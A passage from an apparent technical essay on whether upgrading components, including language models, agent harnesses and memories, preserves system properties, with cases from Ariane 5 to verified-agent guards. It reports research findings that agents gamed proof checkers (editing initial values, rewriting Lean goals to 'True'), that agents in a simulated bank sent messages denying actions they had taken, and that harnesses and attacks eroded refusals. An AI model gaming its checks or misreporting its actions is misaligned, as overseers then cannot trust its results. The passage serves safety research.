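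In contract terms, the alignment software assumed that horizontal velocity would stay low for the first 40 seconds of flight. A change to the rocket, not to the software, violated that assumption. A check that examines only new modules can miss this kind of failure, because the module that fails is an old one with a good record. Developers also need to check whether each upgrade satisfies the assumptions of every module they leave in place, and they can do this only for assumptions that someone has written down.

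The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers also replaced the units with software stand-ins in simulations of the complete flight, partly because they regarded the real units as fully qualified on their own. The board concluded that testing the unit with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem, and that including it in the full simulations could have exposed it too. It recommended that the developers identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it receives from equipment.

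### When two telephone features conflict

Telephone companies have long had trouble with unexpected interactions because they add many optional features to the same basic service. Pamela Zave of AT&T describes this problem in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999). A feature is an addition to what a system can do, and features interact when one modifies or influences another.

Call Forwarding can defeat Call Blocking. For example, Carol has blocked calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature redirects the call to Carol and changes its source address to Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Bob's address is not on Carol's block list, so the blocking feature lets Alice's call through.

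Both features work as their designers intended, but the designers gave the source address different meanings. For Call Forwarding, it identifies the person responsible for that part of the call, and for Call Blocking it identifies the caller. Zave lists signals with more than one meaning among the common causes of feature interaction. A similar error occurred on Ariane 5 when the main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data. To prevent such errors, a contract has to specify what a message means as well as its format.

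Zave emphasises that many interactions are useful. For example, if a phone is busy, one feature might offer voicemail while another forwards the call. A system can rank the two and apply only the higher one. The lower-ranked feature then does nothing, even though it should act according to its own description. The designers want this behaviour, and they can add a third feature without rewriting the first two. A rule against all interactions would therefore prevent some good designs. The contracts should instead include the ranking, so that a feature is required to act only if no higher-ranked feature applies.

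### Can every module be correct in an unsafe system?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety and reliability are different properties. A component is reliable if it consistently meets its requirements, but a system is safe only if it avoids accidents.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed during its descent to Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was expected. But the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as evidence of landing, so the software shut down the engines too early. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. She calls this a component interaction accident.

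Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem. *System safety* (2018), which discusses her work, explains that this shifts the emphasis from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on the system's behavior.

A defender of the upgrade argument can reply that the Lander's specifications were incomplete. If the legs' contract had stated that unfolding could produce a landing signal, nobody could have proved that the engines would keep running until touchdown. The same reply applies to Ariane 5, since the inquiry board attributed the loss to specification errors as well as design errors. Neither accident contradicts the replacement theorem, which applies only when the contracts imply the system-wide property and cover every relevant interaction.

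This reply is correct, but it makes the theorem harder to use. If a specification counts as complete only when no accident happens, developers can't tell in advance whether theirs is complete. The Lander's engineers could have checked both components against their requirements and found nothing wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a way to find missing assumptions, and checking modules against existing contracts might not reveal them.

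Leveson's examples show that reliable components are not enough when the requirements are wrong, but they don't show that modular proofs are useless. Leveson's approach requires engineers to find constraints on the whole system and enforce them, and some of these constraints could become the missing contracts.

Dangerous interactions are not inevitable. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and can interact in many ways, but Dulac and colleagues reply that designers can often loosen the links. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits the interactions between them. It also keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Such designs may reduce efficiency somewhat, but they make it easier to establish a claim about the interface.

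### What a sound interface claim requires

Suppose the purchasing assistant's developer claims that the planner and the estimator interact only by exchanging item names and estimated prices. To support this claim, the developer first needs to identify every resource the modules share, including memory, files and network access. They might share a daily allowance of 500 web requests. A new estimator that consults 20 shops for each of 25 items would use the whole allowance, and the planner could not place any orders. The developer can prevent this by giving each module its own allowance and enforcing it outside the modules.

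An estimate can also go out of date before the planner uses it. It may be within 5 percent of the real price when the estimator produces it, but a new planner might spend six hours comparing options before it buys. If the price rises by 8 percent in that time, the estimator's margin no longer keeps spending within the limit. The contracts should therefore state how long an estimate remains valid and require the planner to request a new one after that.

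Modules can also obstruct each other by acting at the same time. Zave describes a feature that waits until two phones are free, calls its subscriber, then calls the other person. The feature would work if only Alice used it to reach Bob, but if Bob is also using it to reach Alice, the two copies may start together and both fail. Each then waits the same short time and tries again, and this can continue indefinitely even though both phones are free between attempts.

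The contracts also have to cover failure. An estimator that can't find a price might return an error message, last month's price or zero, and the contract has to specify which so that the planner can interpret it correctly. The best choice depends on the rest of the system. After the Ariane 5 accident, the inquiry board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data, because a rocket cannot fly without guidance. The purchasing assistant can skip an item, so in its case an error message is safer than a guess.

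Finally, the developer has to consider how each module affects the others while they wait for it. In another of Zave's examples, a conference system calls Alice's number. While a feature called Find Me looks for her, it plays a message asking the caller to wait. The conference system treats the message as a person answering and asks for a PIN. When none arrives, it hangs up before Alice can reach the phone.

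The purchasing assistant could lose money in a similar way. Suppose it has planned three purchases that will cost 99.75 in total, and the shop is slow to confirm one of them, an order for 42. The planner treats the order as failed and sends it again. If the shop accepts both orders, the assistant spends 141.75. This breaks the planner's guarantee about what it buys, but a test with a shop that always responds immediately would not reveal the fault. One solution is to give each order a unique number and have the shop ignore duplicates, which means the shop needs a contract as well.

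## Learned modules whose improvement makes the system worse

Developers usually train a model because nobody can write down exactly what it should do. For example, nobody knows a formula that separates images of pedestrians from images of lamp posts, so a learning algorithm has to find one from labelled examples. The resulting model has a test score, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of examples, but rarely a contract. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts such models with a program that calculates taxes. Each step of the calculation is right or wrong for a given input, so a single wrong result means the program has a bug. A model that is right 99 percent of the time may be good enough for its purpose, and its developers expect the remaining errors.

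A test score is an average, so it can improve while a guarantee fails. It also doesn't show which inputs the errors affect, and other modules may depend on that. Suppose the purchasing assistant's estimator is always 4 percent too low, and developers train a planner on its figures. The planner will learn to leave room in the budget for the error. If a new estimator is exactly right, the planner will still leave that room, and some of the budget will go unused. This is entanglement, in which one learned module depends on unstated features of another, including its errors. No description of the interface mentions the 4 percent, and the planner's developers may not know about it.

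Retraining the planner on the new estimates would remove this dependence. But *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic study of the problem, showed that improving one model can make a system worse even after such retraining.

### How an improvement can defeat itself

Wu and colleagues describe a system as a network of models in which information flows one way. A model is upstream of the models that use its output, directly or indirectly, and they are downstream of it. An improvement to a model is self-defeating if it lowers the model's error on its own test but raises the error of at least one downstream model, even after developers retrain the downstream models to suit the new version.

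The definition assumes that developers train the models separately. Training them together might prevent some of these failures, but it is often impractical. A cloud provider may own one of the models, for example, or thousands of downstream models may depend on the same one.

To explain how an upgrade can backfire, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L be its expected loss, meaning its average error on new inputs, and let L₀ be the lowest loss that any method could achieve. Two other quantities lie between them. L₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve using the upstream model's output. L₂ is the lowest loss possible for the type of downstream model actually in use. Then

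L − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂)

If an upgrade increases L, at least one of the three terms must have grown.

The upstream error, L₁ − L₀, measures how much the downstream model loses by relying on the upstream model. It can grow when the upstream model's test measures the wrong thing. For instance, a model that separates cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs almost identically, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds.

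The approximation error, L₂ − L₁, grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better information. Suppose one class of points forms a ring around another, but an inaccurate upstream model shifts the whole ring to one side. A downstream model that can draw only straight lines can then separate the two classes. Once the upstream model puts the ring in its correct place, no straight line can separate them.

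The estimation error, L − L₂, comes from limited training data. In one illustration by Wu and colleagues, the downstream model has only six labelled examples. More accurate inputs require a more complicated boundary between the classes, and six examples are too few to find it.

Another problem arises when two upstream models, u and v, feed a third. The best choice of v then depends on u. Let B be the lowest loss that a downstream model could achieve if u had its ideal partner in place of v. The upstream error splits again:

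L₁ − L₀ = (L₁ − B) + (B − L₀)

Wu and colleagues call L₁ − B the compatibility error. Improving u can increase this error, because the ideal partner for the new u may be quite different from the ideal partner for the old one.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has one model that predicts an item's price, another that predicts its delivery cost, and a third module that adds the two. The shop charges 2 for packaging on half its orders and 10 on the other half. This charge is part of the delivery cost, but the price model includes it in the price and the delivery model leaves it out. The two errors cancel, so the total is always right.

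A developer now corrects the price model so that it makes no errors. The total is then too low, by 2 on some orders and 10 on others. Retraining the third module helps a little, since it can learn to add the average charge of 6. But if its inputs don't show which orders have the higher charge, its totals will still be 4 too high on half the orders and 4 too low on the rest. An assistant that plans to spend 99 could end up paying 103. Correcting the delivery model as well would make every total right again.

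Improving an upstream model can also make the system worse if it makes the model's predictions more like those of another upstream model. When two models make different mistakes, a downstream model can learn when to rely on each one. If an upgrade makes the weaker model's predictions identical to the stronger one's, the weaker model becomes more accurate but no longer adds information.

### Better distance estimates and worse detection

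Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. The system takes two images of the same scene from side-by-side cameras. One model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the two images. A fixed formula converts disparity into distance, and two more models use the resulting three-dimensional picture to find cars and pedestrians.

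The old disparity model had learned to minimise errors in distance, and the new one learned to minimise errors in disparity. Since the test also measured disparity, the new model did better, with an average error of 1.21 compared with the old model's 1.28. Wu and colleagues then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

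| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection scores fell for both types of detector, though only by about one point. One pedestrian detector lost almost seven points, while the other barely changed on this measure, but its score for locating pedestrians on a map viewed from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

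Car detection probably got worse because the new model was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range. Within 20 metres, its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond that the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most cars were relatively far away, where a given disparity error causes a larger distance error, because distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and underestimating that by 1 puts the point 0.26 metres too far away. A point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10, and the same error puts it 4.4 metres too far away. In the decomposition, this is an increase in upstream error.

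This can't explain the loss in pedestrian detection, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. But the training data included pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy images of distant pedestrians were making it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. They retrained the detectors without the pedestrians more than 20 metres away. The new disparity model now gave better results than the old one, 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet.

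Changing the training data removed the loss but didn't always improve on the original system. Point-RCNN scored 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it achieved with the old disparity model and all the training data, while Frustum PointNet rose from 43.02 to 46.14.

The new disparity model was better only by a badly chosen measure, and a test of distance errors at long range would probably have favoured the old one. But the two detectors needed accuracy at different ranges, so no single average could represent both needs. A contract that limited the error separately at each range might have excluded the new model. Developers could write one only if they knew how much error each detector could tolerate, which they usually learn by running the whole system.

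The detectors scored much better when given perfect disparities, so enough improvement in the upstream module would help them, even though a small improvement made them worse.

### A corrected detector and a worse caption

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a similar effect in a system that writes captions for photographs. The system's first module lists words for what it detects in the image. The second, a language model that never sees the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions, and the third chooses the best one. To find out which module was most worth improving, the researchers paid people to correct each module's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected versions.

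One photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses and sitting on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After people corrected the list, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model apparently assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it added a person to wear them. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, because correcting one module's mistake made the final result worse.

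Correcting a module usually improved the system's captions. Across 1,000 images, correcting the detector raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 68.0 percent, and correcting all three modules raised it to 86.9 percent. But some kinds of correction did not help. When people corrected only the detector's words for activities, such as "holding", the share fell slightly, from 57.8 to 57.1 percent, partly because the language model could not form sensible sentences with the corrected words.

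Kästner and colleagues interpret the teddy bear caption as a feature interaction, like the conflicts between telephone services. They argue that machine learning worsens an existing problem rather than creating a new one, since ordinary software also has vague or incomplete specifications. Engineers cope by testing the whole system, isolating its parts, and deciding in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, a car whose modules output different speeds can always use the lowest.

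The comparison is useful, but once the telephone engineers understood a conflict, they could add the missing condition to a specification. It is hard to see what condition would have prevented the teddy bear caption, because the corrected word list was accurate and the language model's preference for common situations usually improves its captions.

### New models in old agents

Agents built on language models have similar problems, because developers write prompts and workflows to suit a particular model's behavior. One developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that a change of model version could make a whole system regress or improve, even with nothing else changed. Another said that workarounds for an older model's weaknesses had become "shackles" on a stronger one.

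Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, in three coding agents. All three then solved fewer of the 500 test problems. Live-SWE-agent fell from 78.0 to 71.2 percent, mini-SWE-agent from 76.8 to 75.6, and Wang and colleagues' own agent from 77.2 to 77.0. The two smaller drops amount to six problems and one problem, which could easily be chance. The largest is harder to attribute to chance, although the earlier figure for that agent combines a published result with a local rerun.

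The effect of a new model can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared language models' judgements of how relevant search results were with human judgements. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.80 to 35.63 percent on one dataset. With another prompt, which breaks the judgement into a series of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 38.95 to 45.06 percent.

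Even a successful upgrade can introduce new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but under the first prompt 5.7 percent of the judgements went from right to wrong. Such errors matter especially if the model is used to check upgrades, because the new version may accept some that the old one would have rejected.

An agent's memory may also suit one model better than another. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, write notes on 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions using its own notes and the other's. With the full histories, Qwen answered about 91 percent of questions correctly and Llama 71 percent. But with Llama's notes, Qwen scored 33.9 percent and Llama 37.6 percent. An agent that switched from Llama to Qwen and kept its old notes would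 therefore get slightly worse, despite having a better model.

Qwen scored 47.2 percent with its own notes. The main difference was in what the notes contained. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 64.5 percent. When the models instead recorded facts in a fixed format, switching which model wrote them changed the scores by at most 0.11 points. This supports the case for explicit interfaces, although Goyal and Ray had designed the format around the kinds of facts in the histories.

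They also tested an upgrade to the model that converts text into vectors, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to find related passages. Converting the whole memory raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 percent, but converting half raised it only to 47.5 percent. Comparisons between old and new vectors are unreliable, but the system produces no error message because the vectors have the same length.

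### Effects on safety

These changes can also alter how often an agent does something harmful. Retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents, is a common addition meant to make answers more accurate. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3 percent of the time without retrieval and 7.9 percent of the time with it, even when the documents were safe. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) tested five open models and likewise found that safe behaviour without retrieval did not guarantee safe behaviour with it.

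*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies self-improving agents, including a coding agent that recorded strategies from its earlier work and consulted them on later tasks. The agent's underlying model did not change, but its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat these memories only as references raised the rate to just 66.9 percent.

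In another experiment, an automatic method improved an agent's workflow for ordinary programming tasks. The new workflow made three separate attempts at each task and then selected the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, because the selection step tended to choose detailed answers, including harmful ones. If the attempts were statistically independent and the selection step always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which would happen 0.363³, or about 4.8 percent, of the time. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a sensible selection step can remove most refusals even if the model is just as likely to refuse on each attempt.

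The effects of a workflow differ from model to model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with three kinds of workflow. Two had little average effect on safety scores. The third, map-reduce, which divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered the average score by 7.3 percentage points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of these changes may reflect the test's format rather than the models' safety, because map-reduce removed the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, and Gringras found that removing them can by itself change scores by 5 to 20 points.

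Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, avoided this difficulty by recording what agents did in a simulated bank. Four models each handled 156 cases under five harnesses. For one model, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 82.1 to 93.6 percent depending on the harness, while another showed no detectable difference. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others fell just short of statistical significance. Adding a long, harmless customer history raised rule violations from 9.6 to 11.1 percent overall.

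The effects can be larger when someone is trying to misuse the system. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports on an automated attack that keeps revising a harmful request until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 2 percent of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38 to 60 percent when the same model ran in harnesses for scientific work. With direct harmful requests, some harnesses increased compliance and others left it unchanged or reduced it.

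### Where upgrades usually help

Many upgrades work as their developers intend. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested updated skills for coding agents on 80 tasks whose new rules named a specific command, option or file. The updates raised the rate of taking the required action by an average of 23 percentage points across four agents.

Additions aimed directly at safety can also have large benefits. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they worked as agents without a separate step for considering safety. Adding that step, with refusal as an available action, raised the refusal rate above 90 percent, and the agents still completed at least 93 percent of harmless tasks. In the simulated bank, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. This cut violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent without increasing unnecessary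 refusals. It did not reduce violations of a rule that required counting days, probably because the reviewer made the same mistakes as the agent.

Upgrades probably help most when they supply something the rest of the system lacks and can readily use, such as the name of a command. Researchers who study regressions tend to look for systems that have them, so the failures described here don't show how common they are. But they do show that a better test score is weak evidence that a new module will preserve a particular property of the system.

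### Calibration, compatibility and whole-system tests

Wu and colleagues suggest calibration as one remedy, to make a model's outputs more uniform from version to version. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence so that, for example, its predictions with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. A downstream module can then interpret the confidence scores in the same way after an upgrade. But two calibrated models can still make their mistakes on different inputs, so calibration would not have signaled to the car detector that the errors had moved to longer distances.

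Backward-compatible training addresses this more directly by penalising a new model for errors on examples that the old one got right. This would reduce the kind of regression Yu and colleagues found. A related method keeps new vectors comparable with old ones, which could make a partly converted memory less harmful. But neither method protects a system that depends on the old model's errors. In the packaging example, the corrected price model makes no new mistakes, so it is fully backward compatible by this standard, but the total is still wrong.

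Testing the whole system after every upgrade can catch such failures, and both Gringras and Huyut recommend testing each combination of model and harness in use. The tests have to examine what the system does as well as what it tells people. In 26 percent of violations in the simulated bank, the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken. Monitoring systems may need retesting too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider changes the model, because a monitor that compares the agent with its past behaviour no longer has a valid baseline.

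Whole-system tests require many runs when failures are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a violation occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. A system with four modules and ten versions of each goes through 37 configurations if modules are upgraded one at a time, so testing them all would take about 111,000 runs. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests. Teams that upgrade different modules at the same time would also have to test their changes together, which removes much of the benefit of working separately.

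Regression tests can also block good changes. If a developer corrects only the price model or only the delivery model, the total gets worse and the test rejects the correction. The corrections pass only when made together, so a process that tests one module at a time could keep both errors forever.

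## Fixed guards around components that keep changing

Test scores can't show that a new model will always meet its contract. A proof could, but *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes full verification of programs that rely on large language models as computationally intractable. It instead leaves the model unverified and puts a guard around it, which is a fixed, checked program that lets a module's output through only if the output meets the contract. The guarded module therefore still meets its contract after the model is retrained or replaced.

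In the purchasing assistant, a guard on the planner could add up the estimates in each plan and reject any plan that exceeds 95. The estimator is harder to guard, because checking its guarantee requires the real price, which may not be available until later. The developer could instead guard the payment tool, so that it refuses any payment that would take the total above 100. The spending limit would then no longer depend on the planner or the estimator, though a bad estimate could still waste money, for example if the assistant bought a printer and then could not afford the ink.

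Many agents already have partial guards. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints that agent programs place on their calls to language models, and found that the programs themselves enforce 78 percent of them. But 67 percent of the constraints on prompts are only requests to the model, which no code checks. One trading agent prompts its model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A new model might follow such requests less often, and the program would not detect the change.

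### A contract that holds for every model

SEVerA, Banerjee and colleagues' system, allows no direct calls to a model. Each call has a precondition Φ, which its input must satisfy, and a postcondition Ψ, which its output must satisfy. A rejection sampler samples outputs from the model one at a time and returns the first that satisfies Ψ. After each failure, it adds the failed conditions to the next prompt. If five attempts fail, an ordinary program called the fallback produces the output. A proof checker has already verified that the fallback satisfies Ψ on every input that satisfies Φ.

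For example, one guarded call returns a number between two limits. If the limits are 0 and 1 and the model's last attempt is 1.7, the fallback returns 1. Another call adds annotations to a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to help the verifier prove that the program is correct. The output must be a valid program that differs from the original only in its annotations, and the fallback returns the original.

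Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let g_θ(x) be the output that the guarded call returns for an input x. The guarantee is:

for every θ and every x, if Φ(x), then Ψ(x, g_θ(x))

The proof has two cases, and neither depends on θ. An output from the model satisfies Ψ because it passed the check, and an output from the fallback satisfies Ψ because of the earlier proof.

With a guard, developers can prove once that all future versions of a module meet its contract, as the replacement theorem requires. But a program must be able to compute Ψ from the input and the output. A guard can check that a sum is at most 95, but not that a plan is the one the owner would like best. The task also needs a fallback that meets the contract without the model.

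### Building an agent from guarded calls

Banerjee and colleagues use these local guarantees to prove properties of a whole agent. SEVerA works in four stages:

1. Ideation. A planner, itself a language model, proposes guarded calls suited to the task, with their contracts and fallbacks. Dafny's verifier checks the fallbacks.

2. Search. The planner writes a program that combines the guarded calls with ordinary functions.

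3. Verification. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification, relying only on the contracts of its parts. If the proof fails, the planner gets the error and tries again.

4. Learning. Training adjusts the models inside the guards to perform the task better and to pass the checks more often.

SEVerA repeats these stages, guiding the planner with examples that earlier agents handled badly, and returns the highest-scoring verified agent.

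One task is to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data. The specification requires the answer to be at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is 1 or more. The verifier rejects the candidate ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, because the answer would be too low if both were 0. It accepts ax^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For larger x, the reverse holds, so x^d is at least √x. Multiplying by a can't reduce these values because a is at least 1. Training can therefore use any values in these ranges, and it produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which almost exactly reproduces the formula.

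By the soundness theorem, any agent SEVerA returns satisfies the specification on every valid input. The theorem depends on facts the user supplies about the ordinary functions, including their contracts. Banerjee and colleagues assume these facts are correct and place their verification outside SEVerA's scope. They also assume that the tool that translates Dafny programs into Python preserves their meaning. None of these unproved assumptions is about how a language model behaves.

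### What the tests of SEVerA measured

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on Dafny programs, school mathematics problems (GSM-Symbolic) and simulated customer service (τ²-bench), among other tasks. None of its outputs violated a specification. It also performed better than the best existing method on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Best existing method | SEVerA | Cases decided by the fallback |
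|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9 percent | 97.0 percent | 5.1 percent |
| DafnyBench | 81.6 percent | 89.1 percent | 7.9 percent |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7 percent | 66.0 percent | 2.1 percent |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2 percent | 53.6 percent | 15.6 percent |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4 percent | 52.6 percent | 21.6 percent |

The theorem predicts the absence of violations seen in the tests, so this result mainly supports its assumptions about the checks and the translation. Without the constraints, the same search method produced agents that broke the airline's policies in 25.5 percent of interactions. The size of the performance gains is less certain, because only 38 airline tasks remained for testing after Banerjee and colleagues set aside training tasks and examples. SEVerA completed 20 of them and the existing method completed 15.

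SEVerA attributes most of the improvement to the constraints, which prevent the planner from taking shortcuts. In earlier work on Dafny, agents made programs verify by changing the initial value of a variable, and checks that compared the programs as text missed the change. SEVerA compares the programs' structure instead. A guard with the older check would have approved those changes, whichever model it contained.

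Only some of the experiments tested whether the guarantee survives retraining. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised accuracy from 53.2 to 66.0 percent, and there were still no violations. The Dafny experiments involved no retraining because the parameters of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not accessible. The customer service experiments also involved none, because it would have cost too much.

A system can meet its specification every time and still give many wrong answers. On GSM-Symbolic, the specification required only a well-formed mathematical expression, and about a third of SEVerA's expressions were well formed but wrong. *Soteria* (2026), which describes another system for enforcing specifications on agents, calls a run conformant if it satisfies every specification and every tool's precondition, and useful if it achieves what the user asked for. If an upgrade makes a guarded model worse, runs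 can stay conformant while relying on the fallback more often. Developers therefore still need to test performance after an upgrade, and a rising fallback rate is a useful warning.

### A proof for every tool call

Checking an output is enough when only the output matters. A tool call also has effects in the world, some of which may depend on things the agent can't see. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires the agent to prove that each call is acceptable before it runs.

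In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to a designated consulate. A program called the Airlock controls all the tools. When the agent requests a tool call, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove and checks the agent's proof. If the proof is wrong, the call doesn't run. Checking a proof is comparatively easy, even when finding one is difficult.

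More precisely, let s be a state of the contract's records, and let C(s) mean that all the clauses hold in that state. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, might pass through or end in state s′. The agent must prove the following for every state s that satisfies C and is consistent with what it can see:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
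- Every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds satisfies C(s′).

The "at least one" condition rules out calls that the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise pass automatically, much as a module with no traces meets every contract. The records may also change while the agent is writing its proof, so the proof has to cover a stated number of the Airlock's own steps during that time.

This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed list of permissions. A rule that capped each night at 600 euros would protect the budget, but it would reject a plan to spend 900 on one night and 500 on each of the other two. Ciliberto and colleagues' system allows all three bookings, because each keeps the total within 2,000.

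The Airlock has to write the statement to be proved, since an agent that wrote its own could choose an easy one. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a system for submitting proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. An agent could change the notation so that the required statement became "True", which is trivial to prove.

The guarantee for a whole run follows by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and both the approved calls and everything the Airlock does between them preserve C. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or abilities. The clauses would still hold if the travel agency replaced its model halfway through the job, or if an attacker took control of the model.

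### From correct records to a safe world

The induction concerns the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its money and its passport. Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two with three conditions:

- Coverage: the model D includes every state that the tool can really produce, including temporary states and changes that come from outside.
- Fidelity: the records remain a true description of the world while tools run and while they wait.
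- Adequacy: whenever the records are true and satisfy the clauses, the world is safe in the intended sense.

The agent must also be able to act only through the Airlock. This restriction is a form of partitioning. Under this condition, developers can prove coverage and fidelity once, without studying any particular agent.

The payment module shows how the conditions work. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to issue a payment instruction, it records the instruction and its spending limit. For instruction j, let r_j be the recorded limit, u_j the limit the provider has issued, and a_j the amount that merchants have charged. Fidelity means that

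a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j

If the recorded limits total at most 2,000 euros, so do the charges. The order of the steps matters because a merchant could charge the account before the provider's acknowledgement arrives. The Airlock also keeps the record if a request times out, since the payment may still go through. A retry reuses the same identifier to prevent a duplicate.

This argument partly depends on the provider never allowing charges above the limit it has issued, which no proof about the Airlock's software can establish.

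### Combining payments with bookings

Ciliberto and colleagues want developers to be able to reuse proofs about payments and bookings, both of which a travel contract needs. They define a capability module as a set of tools, its records, and a statement of how those records describe the world. The booking module's records, for example, are a log of the hotel's replies. Each module also has an idle tool, which describes everything that may happen while the module waits. The payment module's idle tool must allow for charges from earlier instructions.

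Their local-to-global theorem says when the separate proofs are enough. Suppose that tool U from one module runs together with tool V from another, where either may be the idle tool. Write E(U) for all the changes to the first module's records and part of the world that its proofs allow while U runs, and E(V) for the corresponding changes to the second module. The compatibility condition is:

E(U and V together) ⊆ E(U) × E(V)

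Running one module must not cause any change that the other module's proofs exclude. If this holds for every combination in use, and each module has coverage and fidelity, the whole system has them too. The proof divides a combined effect into each module's part. Each module's own proofs already cover its part, and the results together cover the whole.

Suppose a merchant charges an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel. The payment module can handle this because its idle tool allows for late charges. Suppose a developer then upgrades the booking tool to also pay the hotel's deposit from the same payment account. The payment module's proofs assume that only its own tools issue instructions. Even if the new booking tool meets its own specification, it can create charges that the payment records omit, so the combined system could exceed its budget.

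The compatibility condition makes precise the upgrade argument's fourth premise, that modules interact only as their contracts describe, but someone still has to show that the condition holds for the real tools. It must be checked again when a tool or the service behind it changes, but not when the agent's model changes.

Adding a record can also cause trouble, even if it changes nothing else. Suppose a developer adds a register that links each payment to a hotel booking. If the hotel cancels on 5 May, an entry that means "the hotel confirmed this room on 3 May" stays true, but one that means "this room is still held" becomes false. No module has touched the entry, and the payment and booking modules may both be working exactly as their proofs describe. But the agent could now use the false entry to prove that the trip is fully booked and collect its fee.

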